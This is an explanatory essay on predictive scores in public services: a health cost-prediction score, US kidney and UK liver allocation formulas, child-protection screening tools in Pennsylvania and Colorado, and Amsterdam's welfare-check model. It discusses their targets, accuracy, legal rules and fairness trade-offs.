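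### Repairs

After finishing their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the score's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a target that combined predicted cost with predicted health, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the health part predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The measure of improvement was therefore very close to part of the new target, and an independent measure might show less improvement. Still, changing the target didn't require a new kind of model or the use of race.

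Some health systems now predict outcomes other than cost. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework*, published in 2025, describes a model at UC Davis Health in California that predicts whether a patient will have a hospital stay or emergency visit within 12 months. The hospital set the threshold for outreach based on how many patients its staff could handle. A team that included equity specialists met for two years to develop a way to review such models for bias.

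This target is probably closer to need than total cost is, but it still measures care used. In the 2019 study, Black patients had more emergency visits than White patients (0.35 a year compared with 0.19) and fewer outpatient visits. Some people may go to an emergency department because they can't get an ordinary appointment, and the model would overstate their needs. Others may stay away even when they are seriously ill, and the model would understate theirs.

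### The American rule on decision tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A rule in the Federal Register (2024) applied this prohibition to "patient care decision support tools". Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* explains that these include tools used to determine eligibility for certain care, so the rule probably covers a care-management score.

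Since May 2025, the rule has required the providers and insurers it covers to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure a protected trait, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. The cost score used age and sex, though not race, so a hospital would have had to consider it. But the score's fault was that it predicted cost instead of need, and checking a model's inputs is an indirect way to find that.

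It is also uncertain how strictly the government will enforce the rule. In 2025, the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* cited changed priorities, a reorganisation of the Department of Health and Human Services and the removal of online guidance. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule, but only where they covered gender identity. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the other provisions, including the one on decision tools, remain in force.

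Another change may matter more for scores like this one. A new federal rule, described in KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026), removes disparate impact as a test under Title VI, the civil rights law from which Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination. A practice has a disparate impact if it looks neutral but harms one group more than another without adequate justification, whether or not anyone intended it. The cost score fits that description well. It is unclear how far the rule limits the provision on decision tools, but a regulator relying on Title VI would now probably need evidence that someone meant to disadvantage Black patients, and the decision to predict cost isn't evidence of that.

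## Kidney allocation and the rejected survival score

Patients had no say in whether the care-management score predicted cost or need. But when the American transplant network planned a survival score for allocating kidneys, patients, surgeons and officials argued for about ten years over what the score should predict. The network adopted something quite different from the first proposal.

People whose kidneys have failed can stay alive on dialysis, in which a machine filters their blood, but most would live longer with a transplant. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the rules for offering organs. According to its *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System*, 92,696 Americans were waiting for a kidney in July 2012, while surgeons transplanted only about 11,000 a year from deceased donors. OPTN's old rules ranked adults mainly by time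 on the waiting list, so a kidney that could last for decades might go to someone with a few years to live, while a young patient might get one that soon failed and have to rejoin the list. David Robinson, who wrote *Voices in the Code*, a history of the reform, told Stanford HAI that this waste was "a moral and legal problem".

### Life years from transplant

The network's kidney committee wanted to give kidneys to the people whose lives they would extend the most. OPTN's *Kidney Allocation Concepts* (2008) explains the score it developed, life years from transplant, or LYFT:

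LYFT = median survival with this kidney − median survival on dialysis.

Median survival is the time at which half of a group of similar patients would still be alive. In OPTN's example, a 55-year-old with diabetes has a median survival of 7.6 years with a transplant and 4.0 years without one, so the LYFT is 3.6 years. The committee also counted each year on dialysis as 0.8 of a year, because patients report a lower quality of life on it. The estimates used 17 facts about the patient, the donor and the match between them.

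The committee presented an early version in Dallas in February 2007. Hundreds of people attended, including surgeons, nurses, social workers, data scientists, transplant recipients and living donors, according to Robinson's account on Tech Policy Press. This version ranked candidates for most kidneys primarily by LYFT. It produced more life-years than any other system the committee simulated, but it substantially reduced transplants for older people. Patients also wanted their priority to rise as they waited, and some warned that people with low scores might lose hope and give up dialysis.

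The 2008 version therefore added time on dialysis:

priority = 0.8 × (1 − D) × LYFT + (0.2 + 0.8 × D) × years on dialysis + 4 × S/100.

D describes the kidney, from 0 for those likely to last longest to 1 for those likely to fail soonest. S is the percentage of donors whose kidneys are incompatible with the patient's immune system. LYFT had 80% of the weight for the best kidneys, not counting the last term, and none for the worst. Older patients would still have lost a lot:

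| Age of recipient | Share of transplants, old rules | Share, 2008 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 18 to 34 | 12.9% | 21.6% |
| 50 to 64 | 37.8% | 29.5% |
| 65 and over | 12.2% | 8.5% |

Under the proposal, people over 65 would have received about 30% fewer transplants, and the youngest adults about two thirds more. Black patients' share would have risen from 32.5% to 37.7%, and the committee chose this version partly because it did more for minority patients than any alternative. There were therefore fairness arguments both for and against the proposal.

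### Why the committee dropped it

Hospitals had a practical objection to LYFT. Transplant candidates need up-to-date medical tests, and many hospitals keep these current only for people likely to get a kidney within a year. Because LYFT depended on the donor as well as the patient, a candidate could be near the top of the list for one kidney and far down for the next, so hospitals couldn't tell whose tests to keep current.

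At a second public forum, in St Louis in January 2009, participants suggested the simpler approach of matching by age. In 2011 the committee proposed giving priority to candidates within 15 years of the donor's age. Critics objected that this used age arbitrarily and broke federal age discrimination law, and the committee abandoned the idea after taking legal advice. It had rejected a purer form of age matching before 2008, partly because matching by age alone leaves out illnesses such as diabetes that also shorten life.

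LYFT might also discourage living donation, because a young patient who expects a good kidney from the network within months has less reason to ask a relative for one. Living-donor transplants for children had fallen after OPTN gave children priority for kidneys from donors under 35, so the 2008 formula capped LYFT's weight at 80%. By 2012 the committee was less worried, because the fall had not been limited to children and widely publicised deaths of living donors might explain part of it.

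### The four-factor score

The compromise, which took effect on 4 December 2014 according to Data & Society, uses a score called estimated post-transplant survival (EPTS). It has four factors: age, years on dialysis, diabetes and any previous organ transplant. For a candidate over 25 who is on dialysis, the formula is

without diabetes: 0.047 × (age − 25) + 0.315 × ln(years on dialysis + 1) + 0.398 if there was a previous transplant

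with diabetes: 1.262 + 0.032 × (age − 25) + 0.216 × ln(years on dialysis + 1) + 0.161 if there was a previous transplant.

A lower score means longer expected survival. The 20% of adults with the lowest scores get priority over other adults for the 20% of kidneys likely to last longest, though some groups, such as children and previous living donors, come before them. The score isn't used to allocate the other 80% of kidneys, and time since starting dialysis is the most important factor for most adults there.

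Age still counts for a great deal in this formula. The legal difference is that the score treats age as one medical factor among several and sets no fixed age limit. The incentive problem is also smaller, because few of the roughly 18,500 candidates in the top 20% can count on quickly getting one of the best kidneys, of which only about 2,200 become available each year.

The score is not very accurate, with a c-statistic (a version of the AUC for survival times) of 0.693. A model with every relevant fact in the network's records reached only about 0.71, so using four factors lost very little accuracy. OPTN argued that 0.693 was good enough for dividing candidates into two broad groups, though not for ranking them individually. That is reasonable for people far from the cut-off, but small differences in the score decide who gets priority among those near it. This was one of the committee's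 objections in 2008 to a scheme with five bands.

The larger change was that EPTS estimates how long someone will live after a transplant, whereas LYFT estimated how much life the transplant would add. In 2008 the committee had rejected ranking by survival after transplant because it gives no extra priority to patients who would do well with a kidney but die soon on dialysis. It later accepted this drawback for a fifth of kidneys to get a score that people could understand.

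### Two patients under both rules

Suppose Ana is 35, has no diabetes, has been on dialysis for two years and has a LYFT of 9 years. Ben, the 55-year-old with diabetes from OPTN's example, has a LYFT of 3.6 years and has been on dialysis for six years. Neither has had a transplant or has any unusual immune problem. For simplicity, assume that each patient's LYFT is the same for every kidney.

Ana's EPTS score is 0.82 and Ben's is 2.64. Assume that only Ana is in the top 20%.

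| Kidney (share of kidneys likely to last longer) | Ana, 2008 formula | Ben, 2008 formula | First under 2008 formula | First under 2014 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.0 | 4.3 | Ana | Ana |
| 30% | 5.9 | 4.7 | Ana | Ben |
| 60% | 4.2 | 5.2 | Ben | Ben |

The 2008 formula would have ranked Ana ahead of Ben for roughly the best 47% of kidneys. The 2014 rule ranks her first only for the best 20%, and ranks Ben first for the rest because he has spent four more years on dialysis.

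### The life-years given up

OPTN's simulation predicted that under the compromise, people who received kidneys in a given year would live a total of 8,380 years longer after their transplants than recipients under the old rules. The comparable figure for the 2008 proposal was 10,268 years. By this measure, the compromise gave up about 1,900 years, or 18% of the 2008 proposal's predicted gain.

Both figures overstate the gain, because they include years that the recipients would have lived on dialysis anyway. Without those years, the 2008 proposal gained 3,402 years. Multiplying the 2012 simulation's average benefit per transplant by the number of transplants gives a gain of about 2,100 years, so the compromise gave up closer to 40% of the gain. This comparison is rough, since the two simulations used different waiting lists and the 2012 package had other aims. For example, it gave far more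 priority to patients who are incompatible with almost every donor and had been getting about one compatible offer every 11 years.

The number of predicted years that people actually gained is harder to determine. OPTN planned yearly evaluations but warned that changes in donors and improving graft survival would make before-and-after comparisons unreliable. Stedman, Ahearn and colleagues (2025) re-estimated LYFT with data up to 2020. They found that the benefit of a transplant had fallen by less than a year since 1995, and they attribute part of the fall to policies that widened access. Older candidates still gain about five years from a transplant, so losing one would be a large loss for them, but the study doesn't show how many older people lost a transplant because of the 2014 rules.

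### The British liver score

The United Kingdom adopted a score much like LYFT for livers, and it had the opposite effect on age. Since March 2018 the transplant service has offered most livers from brain-dead donors to the compatible patient with the highest Transplant Benefit Score. NHS Blood and Transplant defines this as

expected survival over five years with this liver − expected survival over five years on the waiting list.

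*Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* counts 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor in the calculation.

The five-year limit can change which patient gets a liver. Suppose a 30-year-old would live three years without a transplant and 30 with one, and a 65-year-old would live one year without and 12 with. Over their lifetimes, the younger patient gains 27 years and the older one 11. If only the first five years count, the younger patient gains two years and the older one four, so the older patient gets the liver. The American committee had tested limits of 10 to 30 years for LYFT and found that shorter ones favoured patients who would die soon without a transplant. It rejected any limit because kidney recipients live so long.

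In April 2025 seven patient organisations made the same point about livers. Their statement, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), says the five-year limit underestimates the benefit for younger people. It also quotes a modelling study based on patients assessed in Edinburgh, in which those aged 60 or over had a median score of 1,317 days, compared with 706 for those aged 25 to 49, although both groups were equally ill on standard measures. Predicted survival after a transplant was almost the same, at about 1,600 days within the five-year limit. The difference came from predicted survival without a transplant, which was 263 days for the older group and 861 for the younger.

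If older patients do die that much sooner, there is a good case for treating them first, especially as liver failure has no equivalent of dialysis. Waiting-list death rates also evened out across age groups after the change. But the predictions for younger patients may be too optimistic. If doctors gave the sickest young patients transplants quickly, the data on survival without a transplant would have come from those left on the list, who would have been healthier than average. This would be similar to the problem with the pneumonia records.

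NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then the yearly figure has ranged from 6% to 12%, and survival in the first year after a transplant has not changed significantly. The pandemic disrupted some of those years. None of these figures would show a loss of life-years among young patients, because that loss would come later.

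Counting deaths also leaves out what waiting is like. One patient, who received a liver at 39 after more than three years, wrote, "I wasn't living; I was existing." The patient organisations want the score to include quality of life, though they accept that it is hard to measure fairly across liver diseases.

### Who took part

The Russell Sage Foundation, which published *Voices in the Code*, describes the American process as "relatively inclusive". Participants changed the outcome. Patients asked for waiting time to count, and it counts for much more under the final rules than in the 2007 version. The network also published how its proposals would affect each age group before adopting any of them, so people could object to specific losses.

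But much of the change came from hospitals that wanted a predictable list and from lawyers concerned about age discrimination. Their changes made the system workable and lawful but did not necessarily reflect what patients value. The 2012 proposal's acknowledgments list about 110 people who served on the committees over nine years, and roughly 70% of them were doctors. Most people with kidney failure were not on the waiting list. About 341,000 Americans had kidney failure in 2005, while the list held about 79,000 people in 2008. Some patients reach the list years late because nobody has told them enough about transplants. These patients were unlikely to attend a forum in Dallas, but they benefit from the decision to count waiting time from the start of dialysis.

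So participation probably made the rule more acceptable to those who took part. It is unclear whether it also brought the rule closer to what patients in general want, because a public forum is not a representative sample. The British experience also suggests that consultation may not be enough. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) notes that officials discussed the liver policy's principles with patient groups at annual meetings, yet patient groups still say that the score's weights are unclear. A 30-year-old could agree that livers should go where they do the most good without knowing that the calculation stops after five years. Other public bodies have since consulted people affected by their systems, including Allegheny County in Pennsylvania on child protection and Amsterdam, through its welfare recipients' council, on benefit checks.

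### Plans for both systems

OPTN wants to remove the hard boundaries from kidney allocation. Its January 2025 update (OPTN, 2025) describes a single points score that would combine facts about the patient and the donor, so that nobody would lose priority by falling just outside a category. The committee was then still developing the proposal. OPTN has also proposed removing race and hepatitis C from the index of kidney quality. In the 2012 version, having a Black donor raised a kidney's estimated risk of failure by about 20%, which could move the kidney out of the best fifth.

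In Britain, the transplant service re-estimated the liver score in 2022 and removed the effect of being a hospital inpatient in 2023. A formal review then recommended larger changes. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to the draft from September 2025, reports that the review proposed a simpler score based on need that would no longer use age as an unadjusted factor. Patients could appeal against their priority, and anyone could calculate a score with a public tool. The charity welcomed the proposals but pointed out that the service had left some agreed changes undone for more than five years.

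Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete, and the service entered 2026 preparing to put the review's recommendations into effect. Ian Rowe, one of the two people leading that work, co-authored the study that found older patients scored almost twice as high as younger ones.

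## Child protection screening in Pennsylvania and Colorado

Child protection agencies ration visits by investigators, which are scarce, as donor kidneys are. Everyone on a transplant waiting list wants an organ, so the argument over kidneys was about who should come first, but most parents do not want a visit from an investigator. An investigation may stop ongoing abuse, but it may also frighten a family that has done nothing wrong, and it can end with a court taking the children away.

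Child protection agencies can't visit every family reported to them. Since 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a predictive model to help choose which families to visit, and a large county in Colorado later tested a similar one. The research on both tools is mostly favourable, but some families, disability advocates and civil-liberties groups oppose their use.

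### From a phone call to a score

Pennsylvania law requires an investigation of every report that alleges abuse as the state defines it. The remaining reports, mostly of neglect, go to county call screeners, who decide whether to "screen in" the family for an investigation. Before August 2016, screeners could look up a family's history in a county database, but they had little guidance on how to use it, and nobody could check whether they had looked.

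The Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) uses records from earlier reports, courts, jail and other county services to score each child in a household from 1 to 20. It does not use race. The score is based on the estimated chance that, if the county investigates, a court will order the child's removal from home within two years. The screener sees only the household's highest score. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes the tool, which Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped to build.

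If that score is above 17 and at least one child is 16 or under, the screener sees a high-risk notice instead of a number. The county then investigates unless a supervisor approves closing the report. A low-risk notice recommends closing reports with low scores and no young children, but screeners can ignore it without approval. The investigators who visit families do not see the score.

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool predicts whether a child will be removed from home, although the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page about it describes the score as an estimate of "the likelihood of a child experiencing harm within two years". Removal also depends on what investigators and judges do, so the records miss harm that nobody noticed and include children whom officials removed unnecessarily. The model could therefore predict removal more accurately than harm, just as a health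 care model could predict cost more accurately than need.

### The argument from accuracy

Before the launch, the county asked two academics, Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, to review the plan. In *Ethical Analysis* (2017), they noted that screeners were already making these decisions and making mistakes. They judged the tool more accurate than professionals or simpler scoring forms, and concluded that declining to use the most accurate tool available would be ethically questionable.

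Suppose 1,000 reports include 100 children who will need protection, and the county can investigate 300 of the reports. If screeners find 50 of the children, they miss the other 50 and send investigators to 250 families unnecessarily. If the county uses a better ranking and finds 65, it misses 35 children and makes 235 unnecessary visits. Both kinds of error fall, so the county can protect more children while investigating fewer families unnecessarily.

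This works only if the tool is more accurate about which children need protection. If officials remove poor or Black children more readily for the same parental conduct, improving the tool's predictions of removal could make it less accurate about need. Dare and Gambrill accepted that the records might reflect bias, but they thought it mattered less here than in policing. A model that sends police to search young Black men because police searched them before can entrench the bias. They argued that a child protection visit, by contrast, lets a professional find out the family's situation and offer help. Critics would answer that the visit is also the first step towards losing a child, so many parents won't experience it as help.

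The reviewers approved with conditions. They thought it important that the county would score families only after a call, because the call gave the county some reason to look at their records. They also asked for staff training, limited access to scores, continued monitoring, effective and adequately funded services, and rules on using information about relatives who were not the main concern of the call.

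In its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017), the Allegheny County Department of Human Services endorsed the accuracy argument. It went further than the reviewers by saying that consent and privacy were not relevant concerns, because screeners could already see all the data. The county gave staff three hours of training, restricted access to the score and hired two organisations to evaluate the tool.

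The county also changed its policy on field screens, in which staff check on a family in person before deciding whether to investigate. Research for the county had found that screeners were more inclined to screen out Black children when a field screen was compulsory, and more inclined to screen them in when it wasn't. The county lowered the age for compulsory field screens but let staff choose to do one at any age. It's not clear that this would reduce disparities, since the favourable evidence was for compulsory field screens.

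Wexler (2018), who directs the National Coalition for Child Protection Reform, complained that one of the reviewers was a colleague and co-author of one of the tool's designers. That relationship is a good reason to want a second opinion, though it doesn't show a mistake in the reviewers' argument.

Families' influence is harder to judge, because Allegheny County's web page lists "community engagement" among the steps before the launch, but not what residents asked for or what changed as a result. The county has been more open about its own work. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) collects eight documents, including the method, the ethical review and the county's reply. When the county later planned a separate model for Hello Baby, a programme for new parents, it again sought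 two outside reviews, according to the department's *Response to Independent Reviews of the Hello Baby Predictive Risk Model* (2020).

### Poverty, disability and hidden scores

Parents who rely on public services have more records in a county database than parents who pay for private help. Eubanks (2018), defending the book *Automating Inequality* against the county's criticism, wrote that the agency readily admits the tool oversamples households on public assistance. Wexler adds that treating the use of public programmes as a sign of risk can discourage parents from seeking help. If so, some of the children the county wants to protect would be worse off.

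The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group examined the tool's design. The ACLU of Florida reports that households with a disabled member could get a higher-risk label than households without one. The MacArthur Foundation, which funds both groups, says that the model's data include behavioural-health records, which often reveal a disability. It also says the groups criticised design choices including "risk by association" and the lack of any way to amend past data. A parent who has recovered from an illness may therefore be unable to change its effect on the score.

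The ACLU also found that the designers could have built the tool, or presented its results, in ways that might discriminate less, with no meaningful change in accuracy. If several versions are about equally accurate, the county can't justify its choice by accuracy and needs another reason to use a version that is harder on disabled parents. The ACLU says it asked the county and the designers to comment on its analysis but got no response.

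Families also object that they can't see the score, which NCCPR calls an invisible "scarlet number". People refused credit in the United States have a right to know the main reasons, but in the Colorado county even the social workers got no explanation of why a score was high. The list of facts available to that model is public, but the designers and the county agreed to keep secret which of those facts the model uses. Families whom the county decides not to investigate often never learn that anyone reported them.

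### The Colorado trial

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) tested whether giving social workers the score made children safer. In the Colorado county, teams of about five workers meet on weekday mornings to hear each allegation, look up the family's history and agree on whether to investigate. They investigate about 30% of reports.

The model is a logistic regression with an AUC of 0.76. Like the AFST, it predicts removal within two years and gives a score from 1 to 20. The chance of removal is below 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at 15 and 48% at 20. Its inputs exclude race, ethnicity, disability and the new allegation. A high score does not trigger an investigation by default, and the law limits what the score can decide. Workers must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history, and should not investigate a high-scoring family if the allegation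 would not amount to abuse or neglect.

The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports. When a household was first reported, the software randomly assigned it to have its scores shown to the team or withheld, and the household kept that assignment in any later reports. Teams recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it. The comparison includes every child in each group, whether or not the team looked at the score.

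Grimon and Mills counted hospital visits across the state, starting 30 days after the first report. They had chosen six kinds of visit in advance as possible signs of maltreatment.

| Kind of visit | Per 1,000 children without the tool | Change with the tool | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| High priority, such as emergencies | 543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injury | 166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 137 | −12% | 0.335 |
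| Substance use or exposure | 79 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Assault or self-harm | 15 | −34% | 0.142 |
| Diagnosed maltreatment | 12 | −16% | 0.585 |

The fall in injury admissions was about 34 per 1,000 children, with a wide margin of error that runs from 43% fewer admissions to 2% more. An index combining all six measures fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046), but Grimon and Mills had not specified the index in advance. Other ways of combining the measures gave similar results, with p-values up to 0.100. Since all six estimates point to less harm, the tool probably did reduce harm, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

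Hospital visits are an imperfect measure, because children also have accidents and parents might avoid hospitals if they fear the agency. But total visits did not fall significantly, which suggests that parents were not staying away. The trial was too small to show whether the tool changed the number of removals.

Teams seem to have chosen better which families to investigate when they saw the score, and the county did not investigate more families overall. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen the score, compared with 6% when it hadn't. Children whom the teams did not select for investigation also had somewhat less harm later, although this difference was only borderline significant. The tool's designers supplied the scores and ran the randomisation, but the hospital records came from a separate source.

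### Workers with the tool and the tool alone

Teams did not investigate more of the families with high scores. The chance of an investigation hardly rose with the score in either group, so the tool must have helped in some other way.

When the score was available, teams were about four percentage points more likely to mention custody or other children in the home in their notes, and also more likely to mention what was new or urgent in the family's situation. The benefits came almost entirely from complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score summarised a family's history and left workers with more attention for the new allegation. Workers may also have considered whether another visit would help, which a risk score doesn't predict. The agency had already investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children in the previous year.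 These explanations are plausible, but the trial can't rule out that any reminder of family history would have worked as well.

The law did not allow a third group in which the tool decided alone. Grimon and Mills estimated the result from the families whose scores were withheld:

1. They ranked the children by score and assumed that the tool would investigate the top 30%.
2. Where the tool and the workers would have made the same choice, they used what actually happened to the child.
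3. Where only the workers investigated, they assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the visit. This favours the tool.
4. Where only the tool would have investigated, they set the child's harm at max(y − R, H), where y is the observed harm, R is an assumed benefit of a visit and H is the lowest possible value.

Workers using the tool did better than this generous estimate for any R below one standard deviation, though the difference was within the margin of error. An R of one standard deviation would be very large, since harm differed by only about half a standard deviation between children in foster care and other children. Workers using the tool therefore probably did better than the tool alone would have. The tool alone would also have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income families.

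Making investigation compulsory at the highest scores might have added little, because workers who could see the score were already finding many of the children such a rule would catch. Among children who scored 20 but were not investigated, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when workers did not have the tool, compared with 0.1 when they did.

Staff elsewhere have made less use of such scores. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) draws on transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers ignored mid-range scores and seldom changed a decision to match the tool. They thought it relied too much on the past and lacked context, though they didn't object to it on principle. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studies a western county where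 teams could see scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Seeing the score led teams to investigate slightly fewer low-risk families, but the effect faded over time.

Caseworkers' scepticism can be useful. Rittenhouse and colleagues describe an earlier study of a period when a fault in the AFST produced some wrong scores. Screeners were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong.

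### Racial disparities

The Colorado trial provides little evidence about Black children, who made up 3.6% of the sample, or about 170 children. When teams could not see scores, Black children with below-average risk were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with similar risk. With the tool, the gap nearly disappeared. But some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children, so a single decision could change a group's rate by about four percentage points.

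Estimated gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also shrank by 50% to 80%, but these changes could be due to chance. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result for these changes, but Grimon and Mills explain in the February 2026 version that a software error caused it.

In Allegheny County, about half of all reports involve a Black child. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared 79,725 neglect reports from before and after the AFST's launch. Before the launch, the county was 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report if it involved a Black child. After the launch, this gap narrowed by 3.3 points. The gap in removals within three months roughly halved, falling by 1.7 points, although this estimate was significant only at the 10% level.

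The overall screening gap fell sharply at first but later widened again. The reduction lasted among high-risk reports, which the county investigates by default. This suggests that much of the reduction came from the default, which Colorado did not have. Part of the change seems to have come from investigating more high-risk White families. People who want equal treatment may welcome that, but it doesn't help those who want fewer investigations.

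Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein disclose that they still work with the county and have interests in a data consultancy. The study also lacks random assignment, so another change that affected Black and White families differently in 2016 could explain part of the result. The researchers tried to rule this out for removals by comparing against abuse reports, which always lead to an investigation, and got similar results. They also found that screeners missed fewer serious cases among both Black and White children. But they counted a case as serious if it ended in removal, so this finding doesn't address the criticism that removals themselves are biased.

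Other research is less favourable. Haim and Vaithianathan cite a study by Parker and colleagues, in which predictive models increased investigations of poorer families in some counties but reduced disparities in others. They also cite Eiermann's study of 121 counties, which found smaller racial gaps but no clear reduction in later maltreatment assessments. Intervention in poor families may also have increased. Both studies examined models used after the decision to investigate, so their results may not apply to hotline screening.

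### Federal support and a lawsuit

Oregon stopped using a child welfare algorithm, and California abandoned plans for one, partly because of concerns about race. Route Fifty's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* reports that in 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services offered state agencies $6 million to pilot these models. Its Administration for Children and Families says the models can identify urgent cases, as well as low-risk families who don't need to be in the system. An internal report by the same agency concludes that the models' benefits outweigh their risks, but that they can't replace a strong workforce and require transparency about how they work.

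Allegheny County faces a lawsuit from a couple who say the county took their child because of their disabilities. NCCPR (2026), citing the television station WPXI, reported in April that a federal judge had refused to dismiss the case, which only allows it to proceed. The defendants are people, not the tool, but the family's lawyers say that a caseworker told the couple, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk." If true, this suggests that the score reached staff who were not supposed to see it. The Justice Department was also reportedly looking into the tool in 2023, but NCCPR doubts that it still is.

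### People who reject the practice itself

The Colorado trial is good evidence that scores did not lead to more investigations or replace workers' judgement there. Some people object to these tools because they expect effects like these.

Other objections concern things the trial could not measure. Both groups lived in a county with a hotline and investigators, so the comparison doesn't show whether children would be safer if some of the money spent on them went directly to poor families. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite recent evidence that poverty is a cause of maltreatment, which gives that idea some support. If parents avoid public services for fear of a high score, the trial would not detect it, because parents could not know in advance which group they would be in. The trial also didn't measure the distress of families who were investigated but had done nothing wrong.

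Some critics doubt that the agencies have earned their power over families. Laris (2026), in *Weekly Wonk*, introduces an essay by Jill Duerr Berrick, who argues that child welfare faces a crisis of legitimacy, partly because practices such as the collection of survivor benefits have eroded trust. Better choices about whom to investigate would not settle whether the agencies' power is legitimate.

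Rejecting the child protection system is not in itself a reason to prefer screening without a score. As long as the hotline exists, somebody will decide which families to investigate, and if the trial's main estimate is right, withholding the score would mean about 34 more injury admissions for every 1,000 children reported. A critic could reply that families never agreed to this use of their records, but would then have to explain why consent matters more than the injuries. A critic could also argue that making the system work better will make it harder to replace, though nobody has tested this.

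## Amsterdam's welfare application check

Allegheny County kept its screening tool despite objections. Amsterdam tried to address similar objections in advance with its welfare application check, Smart Check. The city chose a readable model, tested it for bias, published a description of it and asked welfare recipients for their views. It still abandoned the system after a pilot of a few months in 2023.

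When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators, who may ask for bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to a city official's figures reported in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint report by journalists from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

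The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over caseworkers' initial review of welfare applications. It wanted to conduct fewer investigations, with a larger share of them justified, and to reduce bias. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) says the aim was to keep people from falling into debt by having to repay excess benefits, rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible. The city hoped to spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

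A flag alone could not lead to a refusal. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, one employee checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second investigated it and a third made the decision.

### The model and its training data

Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid facts that could stand in for them, such as postcodes. The model was an explainable boosting machine, an additive model like the one for pneumonia, so staff could see how much each fact added to a score. They couldn't see from the model which groups tended to have, for example, many addresses. To find out whether the model treated groups equally, the city had to compare its results for each group.

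The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* found that more than half of the training cases had the label "investigation worthy", but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

Smart Check flagged everyone with a score above 0.56. This sounds like a better than even chance that an application was worth investigating, but a model trained on so many positive cases will overestimate that chance for ordinary applicants. If the two populations differ only in their base rates, you can correct a score by converting it to odds:

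real odds = odds from the score × (odds in practice / odds in the training data).

With base rates of 50% in training and 7% in practice, a score of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 1.27 × 0.075, or about 0.096, which is a chance of about 9%. To flag only people with an actual chance of at least 56%, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. These figures are rough because 7% is the share caseworkers flagged, and the true share of applications worth investigating is unknown.

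### Four ways to count wrong flags

In May 2022 the city tested the first version on recent applications. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants:

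| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating (false positive rate) | 43.9% | 25.9% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on three of these measures, but it was harder on Dutch applicants in that its flags on them were more likely to be wrong. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data and 47% of the Dutch ones were worth investigating. The model flagged 59% of the non-Dutch applicants who were worth investigating and 44% of the Dutch applicants who were.

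The city chose to equalise the second measure, the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. It thought the share of flags that were wrong had more to do with efficiency. The false positive share is also practical, because the city could calculate it without investigating anyone the model had not flagged.

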